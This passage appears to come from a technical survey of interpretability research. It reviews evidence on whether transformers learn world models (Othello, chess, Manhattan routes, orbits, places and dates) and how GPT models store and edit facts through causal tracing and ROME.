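But the model may not always need the full board. Nanda and colleagues compared the layer where the probes first read every square correctly with the layer where the model's top moves first matched the legal ones. From about move 30, the top moves sometimes matched in the earlier layer, and this happened more often as the game went on. It still happened when they checked only the squares that make each move legal. Late in the game, few squares are empty and most of them are legal moves, so simpler rules may be enough. The model still used the board late in the game, since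 editing its internal board state after move 30 reduced the average error from 1.99 to 0.11. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the model has several circuits for finding legal moves, or that it makes a rough prediction early and refines it using the board.

The model is also less reliable late in the game. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, found that the total probability it gives to illegal moves rises during the game and reaches 7.1% by move 58. This is a stricter measure than the 0.01% error rate, which counts only the top prediction. They could also read from the activations whether a move was legal and which rule an illegal one broke, but did not test whether the model uses that information.

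Researchers can also test for a coherent world model using only behaviour, without examining activations. If two openings lead to the same position, a model that tracks the board should allow the same continuations after both. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applied this test to both of Li and colleagues' models. The synthetic model did well, and its play stayed almost perfectly legal when the researchers replaced some of its moves with other legal ones. The championship model treated most pairs of equivalent openings differently and quickly began making illegal moves after such replacements. Whatever local rules the synthetic model uses, they produce fairly consistent behaviour. The championship model had far fewer games to learn from, and skilled players reach a narrower range of positions, so rules that work in ordinary play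 may fail outside it.

Even a consistent board representation may be useful only for the task the model was trained on. In 2025, Vafa and colleagues trained new Othello models, then fine-tuned them on small datasets in which the right answer depended only on the board. The models often gave different answers for the same board, and the transformer was no more consistent than one with no Othello training. When the researchers fine-tuned a model to output the board, it often got some squares wrong, but the legal moves on its incorrect board frequently matched those on the real one. These results may not apply to Othello-GPT, because the new models were weaker and only about 90% of their top predictions were legal. They fit the training objective, which rewards a model for distinguishing two boards only when they lead to different legal moves.

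## Do larger models contain world models?

Othello-GPT is a small model trained only on lists of Othello moves. A larger model trained on the same lists might also represent the board, and this is fairly easy to test. It is harder to tell whether a model trained on ordinary text represents the situations the text describes, because a reader can guess most of the next words in a story even after losing track of half of it, whereas any square on an Othello board may determine whether the next move is legal.

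### Seven language models on Othello

Yuan and Søgaard trained GPT-2, BART, T5, Flan-T5, LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5 on Li and colleagues' Othello games. The last three have about 7 billion parameters each. Every model started once from random weights and once from weights pretrained on text. This table shows how often the model's top move was illegal:

| Error rate (%) | Championship, all games: random start | Pretrained | Synthetic, 20,000 games: random start | Pretrained |
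|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 5.6 | 13.6 | 26.8 | 32.4 |
| BART | 4.7 | 13.7 | 31.7 | 35.8 |
| T5 | 4.3 | 3.8 | 28.7 | 36.9 |
| Flan-T5 | 3.6 | 3.7 | 23.7 | 25.4 |
| LLaMA-2 | 5.7 | 7.0 | 35.4 | 41.5 |
| Mistral | 4.2 | 3.3 | 34.4 | 30.6 |
| Qwen2.5 | 5.5 | 6.0 | 37.8 | 39.3 |

After training on all the synthetic Othello games (more than 20 million), every model had an error rate below 0.1%. Pretraining on text usually made the models slightly worse at Othello, and sometimes much worse. Larger versions of the same model made fewer errors, but the smallest GPT-2 outperformed all three 7-billion-parameter models when each started from random weights and was trained on 20,000 synthetic games. The models had more trouble predicting two moves in a row, failing 3% to 6% of the time on synthetic games and 22% to 37% on championship games even after training on all the games.

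Yuan and Søgaard distrust the earlier probes. They argue that a probe can pick up a spurious correlation, and that it does not show how a model arranges information overall, including which squares are neighbours. They therefore compared models with each other. They took the final-layer activations F₁ and F₂ of two models on the same games and looked for a matrix W that turns one set into the other:

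W* = the W that minimises ‖WF₁ − F₂‖

They fitted W either to matched pairs of activations or without telling the algorithm which activations belonged together, a technique borrowed from word translation. The average cosine similarity after mapping was 69% to 93% with pairs and 73% to 97% without. (The abstract mentions up to 99% accuracy in "unsupervised grounding", which is higher than any of these scores.)

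This is weaker evidence that the models represent the board than the earlier studies provided, though Yuan and Søgaard consider it much stronger evidence for a world model. Both models read the same moves and learn to predict the same continuations, so their final layers could agree even if neither represents the board. The models they compared had also seen only 20,000 games, and on synthetic games their top moves were illegal about a quarter to a third of the time. A comparison between models cannot rule out spurious correlations, which the earlier studies had already addressed by editing the model's internal representation of the board and checking its moves. It is more relevant that, in the examples shown, the square whose embedding was most similar to that of the model's chosen move was a neighbouring square. The study establishes that larger architectures learn to play legally, but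 only suggests that they represent the board as Othello-GPT does.

### Chess, from human games

Li and colleagues' model trained on championship games represented the board less accurately than their model trained on synthetic games. This may mean that models learn a world model only from artificial data, but Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, suspected that the championship model had seen too few games. Karvonen trained two models, with 25 and 50 million parameters, on 16 million human chess games, about 120 times the number in the championship set. The models read the games in standard notation ("1.e4 e5 2.Nf3"), one character at a time.

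The larger model's moves were legal 99.8% of the time, and it scored 64% against the weakest setting of Stockfish, a chess program. All 100 of its sampled games had departed from the training games by the tenth turn. Linear probes classified the contents of each square into 13 categories with 99.6% accuracy, compared with 74.7% on an untrained network.

To test whether the model uses this board, Karvonen chose a piece it was about to move and subtracted the probe's direction for that piece on that square. The moves the model then made should be legal on a board without the piece:

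| Legal moves (%), larger model | On the real board | On the board without the piece |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 99.9 | 40.5 |
| Piece deleted from activations | 85.4 | 92.0 |

The model could achieve much of the rise from 40.5% to 92.0% just by no longer moving that piece, so the lower row is more informative. The edited model's moves were legal 6.6 percentage points more often on the altered board than on the real one, so at least 6.6% of them were legal only because the piece was gone, such as moving a queen onto the vacated square. We would expect this if the edit changed the model's representation of the board, although the edit also made the positions of other pieces less distinct.

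Human games, unlike random Othello games, also reflect the skill of the players. A linear probe could tell players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, against 69.3% on an untrained network. Karvonen subtracted the average activations in low-skill games from those in high-skill games to get a "skill" direction. Subtracting this direction lowered the larger model's win rate against Stockfish from 69.6% to 11.9%. Adding it barely helped in normal games, but when games began with 20 random moves, it raised the win rate from 16.7% to 43.2%. The skill probe classified 99.4% of these random openings as low-skill play, so the model had apparently been imitating weak players although it could play better.

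### Places and dates in Llama-2

In 2023, Gurnee and Tegmark (*Language Models Represent Space and Time*) looked for a literal map of the world inside models trained on text. They ran names of places, people, artworks and headlines through Llama-2 and trained linear probes to predict coordinates or dates from the residual stream at the last token of each name. The table shows R², the share of the variation that the probes explained on names they had not seen:

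| | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places in the world | 0.881 | 0.896 | 0.911 |
| Places in the United States | 0.799 | 0.825 | 0.864 |
| Places in New York City | 0.219 | 0.237 | 0.359 |
| Historical figures (year of death) | 0.785 | 0.804 | 0.835 |
| Songs, films and books (release date) | 0.788 | 0.806 | 0.885 |
| News headlines (date) | 0.564 | 0.645 | 0.746 |

A probe can produce a good map even if the model has none. If the model stores only which country each place is in, the probe can learn a latitude and longitude for every country and put each place at its country's centre. To check for this, Gurnee and Tegmark left out one country at a time when training the probe. On an error scale where 0.5 is chance, the 70-billion-parameter model's error for the missing country rose from 0.071 to 0.164. The probe put missing countries in roughly the right direction relative to the others,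 but not in the right place. The error for missing boroughs of New York was 0.433, close to chance. Leaving out a century of historical figures made almost no difference. Gurnee and Tegmark call these results weak evidence that the model represents location, since it might instead store a hierarchy of regions that doesn't follow national borders.

They also ran a small test of causation. One neuron in the 7-billion-parameter model tracks release dates, and fixing it at different values changed the decade the model predicted for a famous song, a film and a book. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) fits curved shapes to the same kinds of data in Llama-2 7B, whereas the original probes looked for straight directions. *More than Correlation* (2023) reports that linear probes recover similar coordinates from DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo.

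Gurnee and Tegmark describe these representations as basic ingredients of a world model. But coordinates are static, so a closer comparison to Othello-GPT, whose board changes with every move, is a language model processing a text in which things change.

### Tracking changes in a text

Suppose a passage says that the key is in box A and the coin is in box B, and then that someone swaps the contents. A model could update its whole representation of the boxes as soon as it reads about the swap. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) calls this a global state update and tests for it with causal interventions. The paper describes a different mechanism, a circuit that reassigns the contents in a way that depends on retrieval.

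*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) also uses patching, on passages in which the contents of boxes change. When a question names a box, the models it covers work out that box's contents from the relevant earlier statements, instead of keeping the state of every box up to date as they read. The paper suggests that pretraining does little to make models learn information that the task at hand doesn't need. Othello-GPT, by contrast, has to predict legal moves anywhere on the board after every move.

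A language model may track the position of every object if it is trained to do so. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) trains or fine-tunes language models to predict where each of several objects ends up after a series of rearrangements. Some models learn what the paper calls an associative algorithm, which resembles combining neighbouring rearrangements in pairs, then combining the results. This takes three rounds for eight rearrangements instead of eight steps, which suits a network with a limited number of layers. Other models first work out whether the total rearrangement amounts to an even or odd number of swaps, which rules out half of the possible outcomes, and then combine the rearrangements.

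Drawing offers another test, because the model changes the picture as it works. *Autoregressive Mosaics* (2026) studies eight open-weight models, trained only on text and code, as they produce pictures by writing code. Before a model starts writing, probes can read a coarse layout from its activations, but only the one the prompt implies. An intervention on the model's representation of the geometry indicates that, once it starts writing, it tracks what it has drawn so far rather than following a fixed plan.

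These studies suggest that current text models represent parts of a situation and use those representations, often at the moment they are needed, which is less than having a complete, continuously updated world model.

### Good directions from an impossible map

The strongest evidence against coherent world models comes from behavioural tests. Checking whether a model's predicted next steps are legal is a weak test, as Vafa and colleagues showed in 2024 with a version of Connect Four that has 1,000 rows and continues until the board is full. A model that picks one of the seven columns at random ignores the state of the board, but more than 99% of its moves are legal because columns are rarely full.

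They proposed two stricter measures, based on a theorem about when two sequences lead to the same state. Compression is the test they used on Othello openings that lead to the same position, applied here to two routes to the same place. They sample 30 continuations in which the model gives every step at least a 1% probability after the first route. If any step falls below 1% after the second route, the pair fails. For distinction, they take two different states and look at continuations that are possible from one but not from the other:

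precision = real distinctions among those the model makes ÷ all distinctions the model makes

recall = real distinctions that the model makes ÷ all real distinctions

They applied these measures to transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters, trained on turn-by-turn directions between intersections in Manhattan. One training set contained the shortest routes for real taxi trips, another contained shortest routes with random variation to imitate traffic, and a third contained random walks. Nearly 100% of the next turns each model predicted were legal, and probes could read the current intersection from the activations 91% to 99% of the time. The model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route between new pairs of places 97% of the time.

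The table adds the results for Li and colleagues' two Othello models. The last three columns show how often a whole route or game stayed legal when the researchers replaced some of the model's steps with random legal ones.

| Training data | Compression | Distinction recall | No detours | 1% of steps | 10% of steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 69% | 8% |
| Varied routes | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 52% | 3% |
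| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| Championship Othello | 0.00 | 0.27 | 100% | 66% | 5% |
| Synthetic Othello | 0.98 | 1.00 | 100% | 99% | 97% |

Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed the street map implied by a model's routes. Their algorithm kept the real intersections and added a false street only when a route made no sense without it. The map from the random-walk model had streets pointing in impossible directions and others that would need flyovers. About a fifth of the routes used for this map were invalid, because they connected randomly chosen pairs of places rather than following typical trips. But when the researchers added random errors to correct routes at the same rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one, which indicates that the model's errors are systematic.

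Still, the model with the impossible map was the one that handled detours well, completing valid routes 97% of the time even when half of its turns were replaced. Its compression score is low partly because the test is strict. It scored 100% when only the next turn was considered, and failed only on longer continuations. An incoherent map can evidently support reliable navigation if its faults lie in places the model rarely goes. The faults had serious consequences for the two models trained on efficient routes, and neither the legality of their turns nor the location probes predicted this.

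Vafa and colleagues also applied these measures to general language models by prompting eight of them with clues about how three people sit in three seats. GPT-4 was always right when the clues allowed only one arrangement. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it judged further clues consistently in only 21% of cases. According to the paper's text, no model exceeded 40%, but its results table lists 53% for the largest Qwen 1.5 model. All eight models date from 2024 or earlier.

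### Kepler, Newton and the test on orbits

Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, which was enough to predict where a planet would be. Isaac Newton explained the orbits with a force that also applies to other problems. In 2025, Vafa and colleagues asked whether a transformer that predicts orbits has also learned the force behind them. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted new orbits with an R² above 0.9999.

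Their test, which they call an inductive bias probe, fine-tunes a model on many small datasets and examines how it generalises. If it has learned Newton's mechanics, it should treat two situations as similar when the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities are similar. The orbit model did not. They also fine-tuned it to predict gravitational force and searched for a formula that matched its answers. The right formula is

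F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. On five samples of solar systems, the search returned five different formulas, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance at all. A simple method that received the true masses and positions led to the right formula every time.

In the Othello test, the answer for each board was a random label of 0 or 1. Othello training did not make the transformer more consistent about a given board, and it made the transformer worse at telling different boards apart. On a scale from 0 (uninformative) to 1 (perfect), the trained transformer scored 0.62 at telling boards apart, compared with 0.84 for an untrained one. It scored only 0.46 on different boards with the same legal moves.

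Random labels are an unusual task, though. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the same kinds of model to predict whether black or white had more discs, Othello training raised the transformer's accuracy from 75.4% to 95.6%. It also helped on two similar questions about the board. The model had therefore learned something about the board that transfers to new tasks, even if it doesn't rely on the exact position for every task.

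Researchers ran a small version of the force test on o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received a planet's positions at 450 times and the force at ten of them, and had to fill in the remaining forces. The models were not told that these values were forces. Most results were poor. The test covered only five solar systems, and newer models have since replaced all three.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute the failure on orbits largely to the training set-up. The original model received each coordinate as one of 7,000 tokens, with nothing to indicate that neighbouring tokens meant neighbouring places. A linear probe on the trained embeddings recovered the coordinates with an R² of only 0.86, and a model that can't measure distances accurately can't compute gravity. In simpler experiments on waves, the error followed

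1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

where V is the number of position tokens and D is the amount of training data. By this formula, doubling the number of tokens takes about 2.2 times as much data to keep the same accuracy.

Liu and colleagues then trained models on plain numerical coordinates, adding noise to the inputs to keep small errors from accumulating. A model given the previous 100 positions represented the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). A model given only two positions represented the force better (0.999) than the ellipse (about 0.9). They call the first model Keplerian and the second Newtonian. The Keplerian model predicted orbits more accurately, so ordinary training for accurate prediction would not favour the Newtonian one.

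The evidence for a Newtonian model is thinner than the R² suggests. With a short time step Δt, the acceleration is approximately

a(t) ≈ [r(t + Δt) − 2r(t) + r(t − Δt)] / Δt²

Here r is the planet's position. A network that receives two positions and accurately predicts the third contains everything on the right-hand side, so a linear probe could recover the force even if the network never uses it as a force. Liu and colleagues rely on such probes, while Vafa and colleagues had tested whether a model could apply what it learned to a new task.

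The Keplerian result is the more important part of the reply because a network can fail every test for Newton's laws and still represent orbits coherently. A researcher looking only for forces would miss that representation. Both groups acknowledge that their methods can find only what researchers specify in advance.

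## Locating and editing facts in GPT models

A language model that completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle" must get this fact from its weights, because the prompt doesn't contain it. Meng and colleagues looked for where GPT-2 XL stores such facts, then tested their answer by editing individual facts there. They also edited facts in GPT-J. GPT-2 XL is about 12 times the size of GPT-2 small, and GPT-J is about four times the size of GPT-2 XL.

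"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" describes a fact as a subject (the Space Needle), a relation (being in a city) and an object (Seattle). The prompt supplies the subject and relation, and the model has to supply the object.

### Causal tracing on one prompt

Causal tracing runs the model on the prompt three times:

1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt normally and the researchers store its internal values.
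2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens. The model can still read "is in downtown", but it has lost much of the information about what is there, so "Seattle" becomes less probable.
3. In the restored run, they use the noisy embeddings again but put back one stored value from the clean run, such as the residual stream at the end of "Needle" after layer 15. The later layers continue from this mixture without further changes.

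The effect of the restored value is

effect = P(Seattle, with noise and the value restored) − P(Seattle, with noise)

In an example from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), noise cuts the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001 on a very similar prompt. If restoring one value raised it to 0.5, that value would have an effect of 0.499. Repeating the restored run for every layer and token maps where the model holds information needed for the answer.

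Meng and colleagues averaged these maps over 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly. Noise reduced the average probability of the right answer from 27% to about 8.5%. Restoring activations had strong effects at the prompt's last token in the last layers, which is unsurprising because the model makes its prediction there, and at the subject's last token in the middle layers. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token after layer 15 recovered 8.7 percentage points, nearly half of what the noise had removed.

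Restoring the output of a single MLP or attention layer had almost no effect, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the subject's last token, the MLP layers recovered up to 6.6 points and the attention layers only 1.6. In another test, they restored the residual stream but kept that token's MLP outputs at their corrupted values. Restoring the lowest layers then no longer helped, while restoring higher layers worked almost as well as before. This suggests that the MLP layers in between turn information identifying the subject into information the model can use to answer.

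Some individual facts don't follow the average pattern. When GPT-2 XL recalls which company made Windows Media Player, the decisive token is "Windows", not "Player". When it recalls where Mitsubishi Electric is headquartered, the decisive token is "Mitsubishi".

How sharply the middle layers stand out also depends on the method. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compared adding noise to the subject with swapping in a different subject, such as the Colosseum instead of the Eiffel Tower. The peak in the middle MLP layers of GPT-2 XL was two to five times as high with noise as with a swapped subject. Restoring ten layers together gave a peak 1.59 times as high as the sum of the effects of restoring each one alone. With swapped subjects, the total effect at the subject's last token was 4.33 times the total at its middle tokens when measured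 by probability, but only 1.22 times when measured by logit difference.

Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model into states it never encountered in training. In GPT-2 small's name circuit, for example, adding noise to the repeated name made the name movers split their attention between both names, while swapping in a different name left their normal attention pattern intact. Zhang and Nanda do not claim that the results with noise are wrong, but tracing is weaker evidence for a narrow location than the original maps suggest. The case for a narrow location therefore depends more on the editing experiments.

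### An MLP layer as a memory

The edits rest on an idea from Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. Leaving out constant terms, one can write an MLP layer as a sum over its neurons:

MLP(x) = Σ f(x · kᵢ) vᵢ

Here x is the layer's input, kᵢ holds the weights going into neuron i, vᵢ holds the weights coming out of it, and f is the non-linear function. The better the input matches a neuron's key kᵢ, the more of its value vᵢ the neuron adds to the residual stream.

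To see what the keys match, they took 160 neurons from a 16-layer language model and collected the 25 pieces of training text that activated each one most. Annotators found at least one pattern for every neuron, such as text about television shows or text ending in a time range. In the upper layers, the word that a neuron's value promoted most (its top word) was the actual next word in the neuron's top example up to 3.5% of the time, compared with 0.0004% by chance. But a typical input activated hundreds of neurons per layer, and in at least 68% of cases the whole layer's top word was not the top word of any single neuron.

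Meng and colleagues therefore treat the neurons of a layer together. In their version, the key k is the list of all the neurons' activations, the value v is the layer's output, and the matrix of output weights W links them:

v = Wk

One matrix can store many key-value pairs, at least approximately. They hypothesize that the key at the subject's last token identifies the subject, and the value contains its properties, such as its city. The middle layers would add up these properties, and attention heads in later layers would copy the result to the end of the prompt. They also conjecture that any of the middle layers could store any fact.

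### Deriving the edit

If this is right, changing what W returns for one key should change one fact. Meng and colleagues do this with a method called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). In an example on their project page, they edit a model so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome.

The edit requires a key, k\*, for the Eiffel Tower. To compute it, the researchers run the model on short random texts that end with "Eiffel Tower" and average the neuron activations at the last token of the name. In GPT-2 XL, they take these activations from layer 18.

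ROME also needs a value for the new fact. Without changing any weights, it uses gradient descent to find an output vector v\* that would make the model complete the prompt with "Rome" if the layer produced it at that token. A penalty keeps the model's predictions after "Eiffel Tower is a" close to the original ones, so that the model still describes the Eiffel Tower as a tower.

The remaining problem is to make W return v\* for k\* while changing its other outputs as little as possible. Let the columns of K be keys from ordinary text and the columns of V the values that belong to them. If W already fits these pairs as well as possible in the least-squares sense, it satisfies

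W KKᵀ = VKᵀ

The new matrix Ŵ should minimise ‖ŴK − V‖² subject to Ŵk\* = v\*. The standard method for such problems adds a term with an unknown vector Λ:

Ŵ KKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λk\*ᵀ

Subtracting the first equation from the second, and writing C for KKᵀ, gives

(Ŵ − W) C = Λk\*ᵀ

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ

The requirement that Ŵk\* = v\* then determines Λ:

Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

The change to W is a column vector multiplied by a row vector, which mathematicians call a rank-one matrix. For any other key k, the layer's output changes by

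(v\* − Wk\*) × (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

The first factor is the gap between the desired value and the current one. The fraction determines how much of this gap is added to the value for k.

Suppose keys have only two entries, and ordinary text contains the key (1, 0) a hundred times and (0, 1) once. If k\* is (1, 1), the edit changes the output for the common key (1, 0) by about 1% of the gap and the output for the rare key (0, 1) by about 99%. A simpler edit that ignored C would change both outputs by 50% of the gap, with about 25 times the total squared error. Meng and colleagues estimated C from 100,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. An edit took about two seconds.

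### Testing the edits

A model could learn to repeat "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" without treating it as a fact. It could also start placing every landmark in Rome. The existing zsRE test was poor at detecting the second problem because it checked unrelated facts chosen at random. Every editing method scored between 23.2% and 24.9% on those facts, about the same as the unedited model's 24.2%.

Meng and colleagues therefore built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements that replace a true object with a less probable one. Each comes with paraphrases and with prompts about similar subjects. They defined three main scores:

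- Efficacy is the share of edits after which the model finds the new object more probable than the true one on the edited prompt.
- Generalization is the same share for paraphrases of that prompt.
- Specificity is the share of prompts about similar subjects for which the true object remains more probable. After the Eiffel Tower moves to Rome, the Louvre should still be in Paris.

"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" compares ROME with fine-tuning, which trains the output weights of one MLP layer on the new statement. A constrained version of fine-tuning limits how much each weight can change.

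| Scores (%) | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, unedited | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |
| GPT-J, unedited | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 96.6 | 10.3 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 99.6 | 47.9 | 78.6 |
| ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 |

Fine-tuning also changed the answers for similar subjects, especially in GPT-J. Constrained fine-tuning avoided most of this damage but failed on about half the paraphrases. ROME handled paraphrases well and lost only 2.7 points of specificity in GPT-2 XL and 4.1 in GPT-J.

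These scores only record which of two objects is more probable, not by how much. After a ROME edit in GPT-2 XL, the new object's probability exceeded the true one's by an average of 97.9 percentage points on the edited prompt and 62.7 on paraphrases. The edit therefore carries over to new wordings, but less strongly than one might infer from the 96.4% score.

The edits also affected longer texts. After an edit that changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, GPT-2 XL described Curie as working with "a fellow physician" and as the inventor of the first vaccine. It described the physicist Robert Millikan as an astronomer both before and after the edit. Fifteen volunteers compared texts from models edited with ROME and with constrained fine-tuning. They were 1.8 times as likely to find the ROME text more consistent with the new fact, but found it somewhat less fluent.

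Two comparisons support the hypothesis more directly. In GPT-2 XL, edits worked best at the subject's last token and in the middle layers, as tracing would suggest, while edits to the late attention layers changed the answer to the edited prompt but failed completely on paraphrases. An earlier method that edits a few individual neurons raised efficacy only from 22.2% to 28.7%. This fits the idea that a fact involves the whole layer, but the method could also have picked the wrong neurons.

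A successful edit shows that a middle MLP layer can hold a fact in a form the rest of the model can use, but not that the original fact was stored there. Hase and colleagues found that tracing a particular fact does not indicate which layer is best to edit.

Meng and colleagues intended ROME as a test of their hypothesis, not as a practical way to update models. It changes one fact at a time, and repeated edits can damage a model. The edits also work in only one direction. Editing a model to give a new location for the Space Needle does not change its answer when it is asked for Seattle's most famous landmark.

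### How the model picks out the right fact

When GPT-2 XL processes "Needle", it can't use the later words "is in downtown", which determine whether the prompt is about the tower's city, height or architect. A memory of the kind that Meng and colleagues describe therefore has to supply many properties at once, and a later computation has to select the relevant one.

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied this choice in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, using about 1,200 CounterFact prompts per model that the model completed correctly. They propose that a model completes "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple" in three steps:

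1. The early and middle layers enrich the subject's last token with many attributes of Beats Music.
2. Information about the relation, being owned by someone, reaches the prompt's last token.
3. Attention heads in later layers use the relation to extract "Apple" from the enriched subject.

Enrichment was measured by converting the residual stream at the subject's last token into its 50 highest-scoring words and counting how many of these, leaving out common words, occur in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. The share approached 50% in the later layers of both models. For the average of the subject's token embeddings, it was only 4.1% in GPT-2 XL and 11.5% in GPT-J.

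They found the source of these attributes by setting the outputs of ten consecutive layers to zero at that token. In GPT-2 XL, removing early MLP outputs lowered the share of related words by about 88%, while removing attention outputs lowered it by less than 30%. The measure is loose, and the enriched representation of a subject contains associations as well as facts. For "Iron Man", the favoured words included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". For Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, they included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok".

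For the other two steps, Geva and colleagues used attention knockout, which prevents the last token from attending to chosen earlier tokens in several neighbouring layers. Blocking the subject's tokens in the middle-to-upper layers reduced the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other tokens reduced it by 35% to 45%, in earlier layers. This order held whether the relation came before or after the subject in the prompt, so word order alone doesn't explain it.

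The answer seems to emerge when the last token attends to the subject. In 68.2% of the GPT-2 XL prompts, the final answer was the word ranked highest in the output of at least one attention layer, compared with 31.3% for MLP layers. Blocking attention to the subject reduced the attention figure to 30.2%. Blocking attention to everything except the subject reduced it to a similar level, as expected if the model has to combine the subject with the relation.

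Before extraction, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the word ranking computed from the subject's residual stream. The attention output raised it to first place, so the heads also do more than copy the subject's strongest attribute. Extraction occurred up to 50% less often when the attention layers received the subject's representation from earlier layers, which shows that extraction depends on the enrichment.

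Attention heads may also store some of the knowledge. In 30.2% of the extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, the weights of a single head linked one of the subject's tokens to the answer. These links were spread over 150 heads in GPT-2 XL, and some heads contained hundreds of them. This differs from Meng and colleagues' account, in which MLP layers store facts and attention only copies them. The analysis is approximate because it applies each head's weights to plain token embeddings, whereas the model normally applies them to the enriched subject representation.

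The three steps do not cover every prompt. In almost a third of the GPT-2 XL prompts, the answer was not the top-ranked word in any attention layer's output. Knockout can also miss information that reached the last token indirectly, through other tokens or in earlier layers.

### The same tests in newer models

Meng and colleagues found similar traces in GPT-NeoX (20 billion parameters), though attention in the first layers seemed to matter more than in GPT-2 XL. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports the same early MLP site and late attention site in four newer models. Recall is more spread out in those that are diffusion models, which fill in masked words instead of generating text from left to right.

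The pattern is less uniform across model families. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) ran causal tracing on 17 models with up to 14 billion parameters. In most GPT and LLaMA models, restoring the early MLP layers had the largest effect. In Qwen models, and in DeepSeek models built on Qwen, restoring the early attention layers also had a large effect. The researchers conclude that these models rely more on attention than on MLP layers to recall facts.

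Choe and colleagues' other results are mixed. When they restored the residual stream in Qwen-2.5-1.5B but kept the most important MLP layer's output corrupted, 84% of the benefit disappeared, compared with only 8% for the most important attention layer. They argue that information can flow around a blocked attention layer. But when they set five neighbouring attention layers to zero, the model favoured far fewer words related to the subject. This fits Venkatesh's finding that removing one group of first-layer heads can ruin factual recall in Qwen2.5, although both experiments may partly reflect general damage. MLP layers appear to matter in all of these models, and early attention appears to matter more in Qwen than in the others.

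Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, asked how many layers a model needs to retrieve one fact. Using 2,000 CounterFact prompts for each of LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, they froze the subject's residual stream after a given layer and checked whether the model still answered correctly. The earliest layer at which it did was, on average, about layer 5 of 32 in LLaMA and layer 8 of 36 in Qwen. This supports the idea that enrichment finishes well before the end of the model.

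They then looked for a minimal set of layers at which the model needed the subject's own values to answer correctly. For "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they replaced the values at some layers with those for Bill Gates and checked whether the model still answered "German". Nearly every fact needed more than one layer. A third of the sets in LLaMA and 79% in Qwen skipped at least one layer. The final enriched subject was often not enough by itself. With the other person's values in the earlier layers, the model answered wrongly in 44.5% of cases in LLaMA and 56% in Qwen, presumably because later tokens also read the subject at those layers.

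For about 80% of the facts, Hochman and colleagues found a different set of layers that also produced the answer, usually longer and deeper in the model. They call the view that facts sit in specific MLP layers "simplistic and misleading". Their method treats each layer's attention and MLP outputs together, so it can't show which of the two supplies a fact. They also acknowledge that the model may never use the alternative layers to produce the answer in a normal run.

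## Does finding a fact show where to edit it?

ROME edits GPT-J (6 billion parameters) at layer 6 because causal tracing, averaged over many facts, points to the early and middle MLP layers. If tracing shows where a model stores a fact, editing that fact should work best at the layers where its tracing effect is strongest. Hase and colleagues tested this on 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completes correctly. They edited each fact separately at nine of the model's 28 layers and compared the success of each edit with the tracing effect at the same layer.

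They scaled both measures so that 1 is the best possible result:

edit success = [P(new answer, after edit) − P(new answer, before edit)] / [1 − P(new answer, before edit)]

tracing effect = [P(right answer, noise and layers restored) − P(right answer, noise)] / [P(right answer, no noise) − P(right answer, noise)]

In the earlier "Seattle" example, the scaled tracing effect is 0.54.

The tracing effect and edit success were almost unrelated. At layer 6 their correlation was slightly negative (−0.13), and in most layers it was close to zero. In a regression, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. For many facts, the tracing effect peaked in layers 1–3 or 16–20, yet ROME's average success at layer 6 was 99%.

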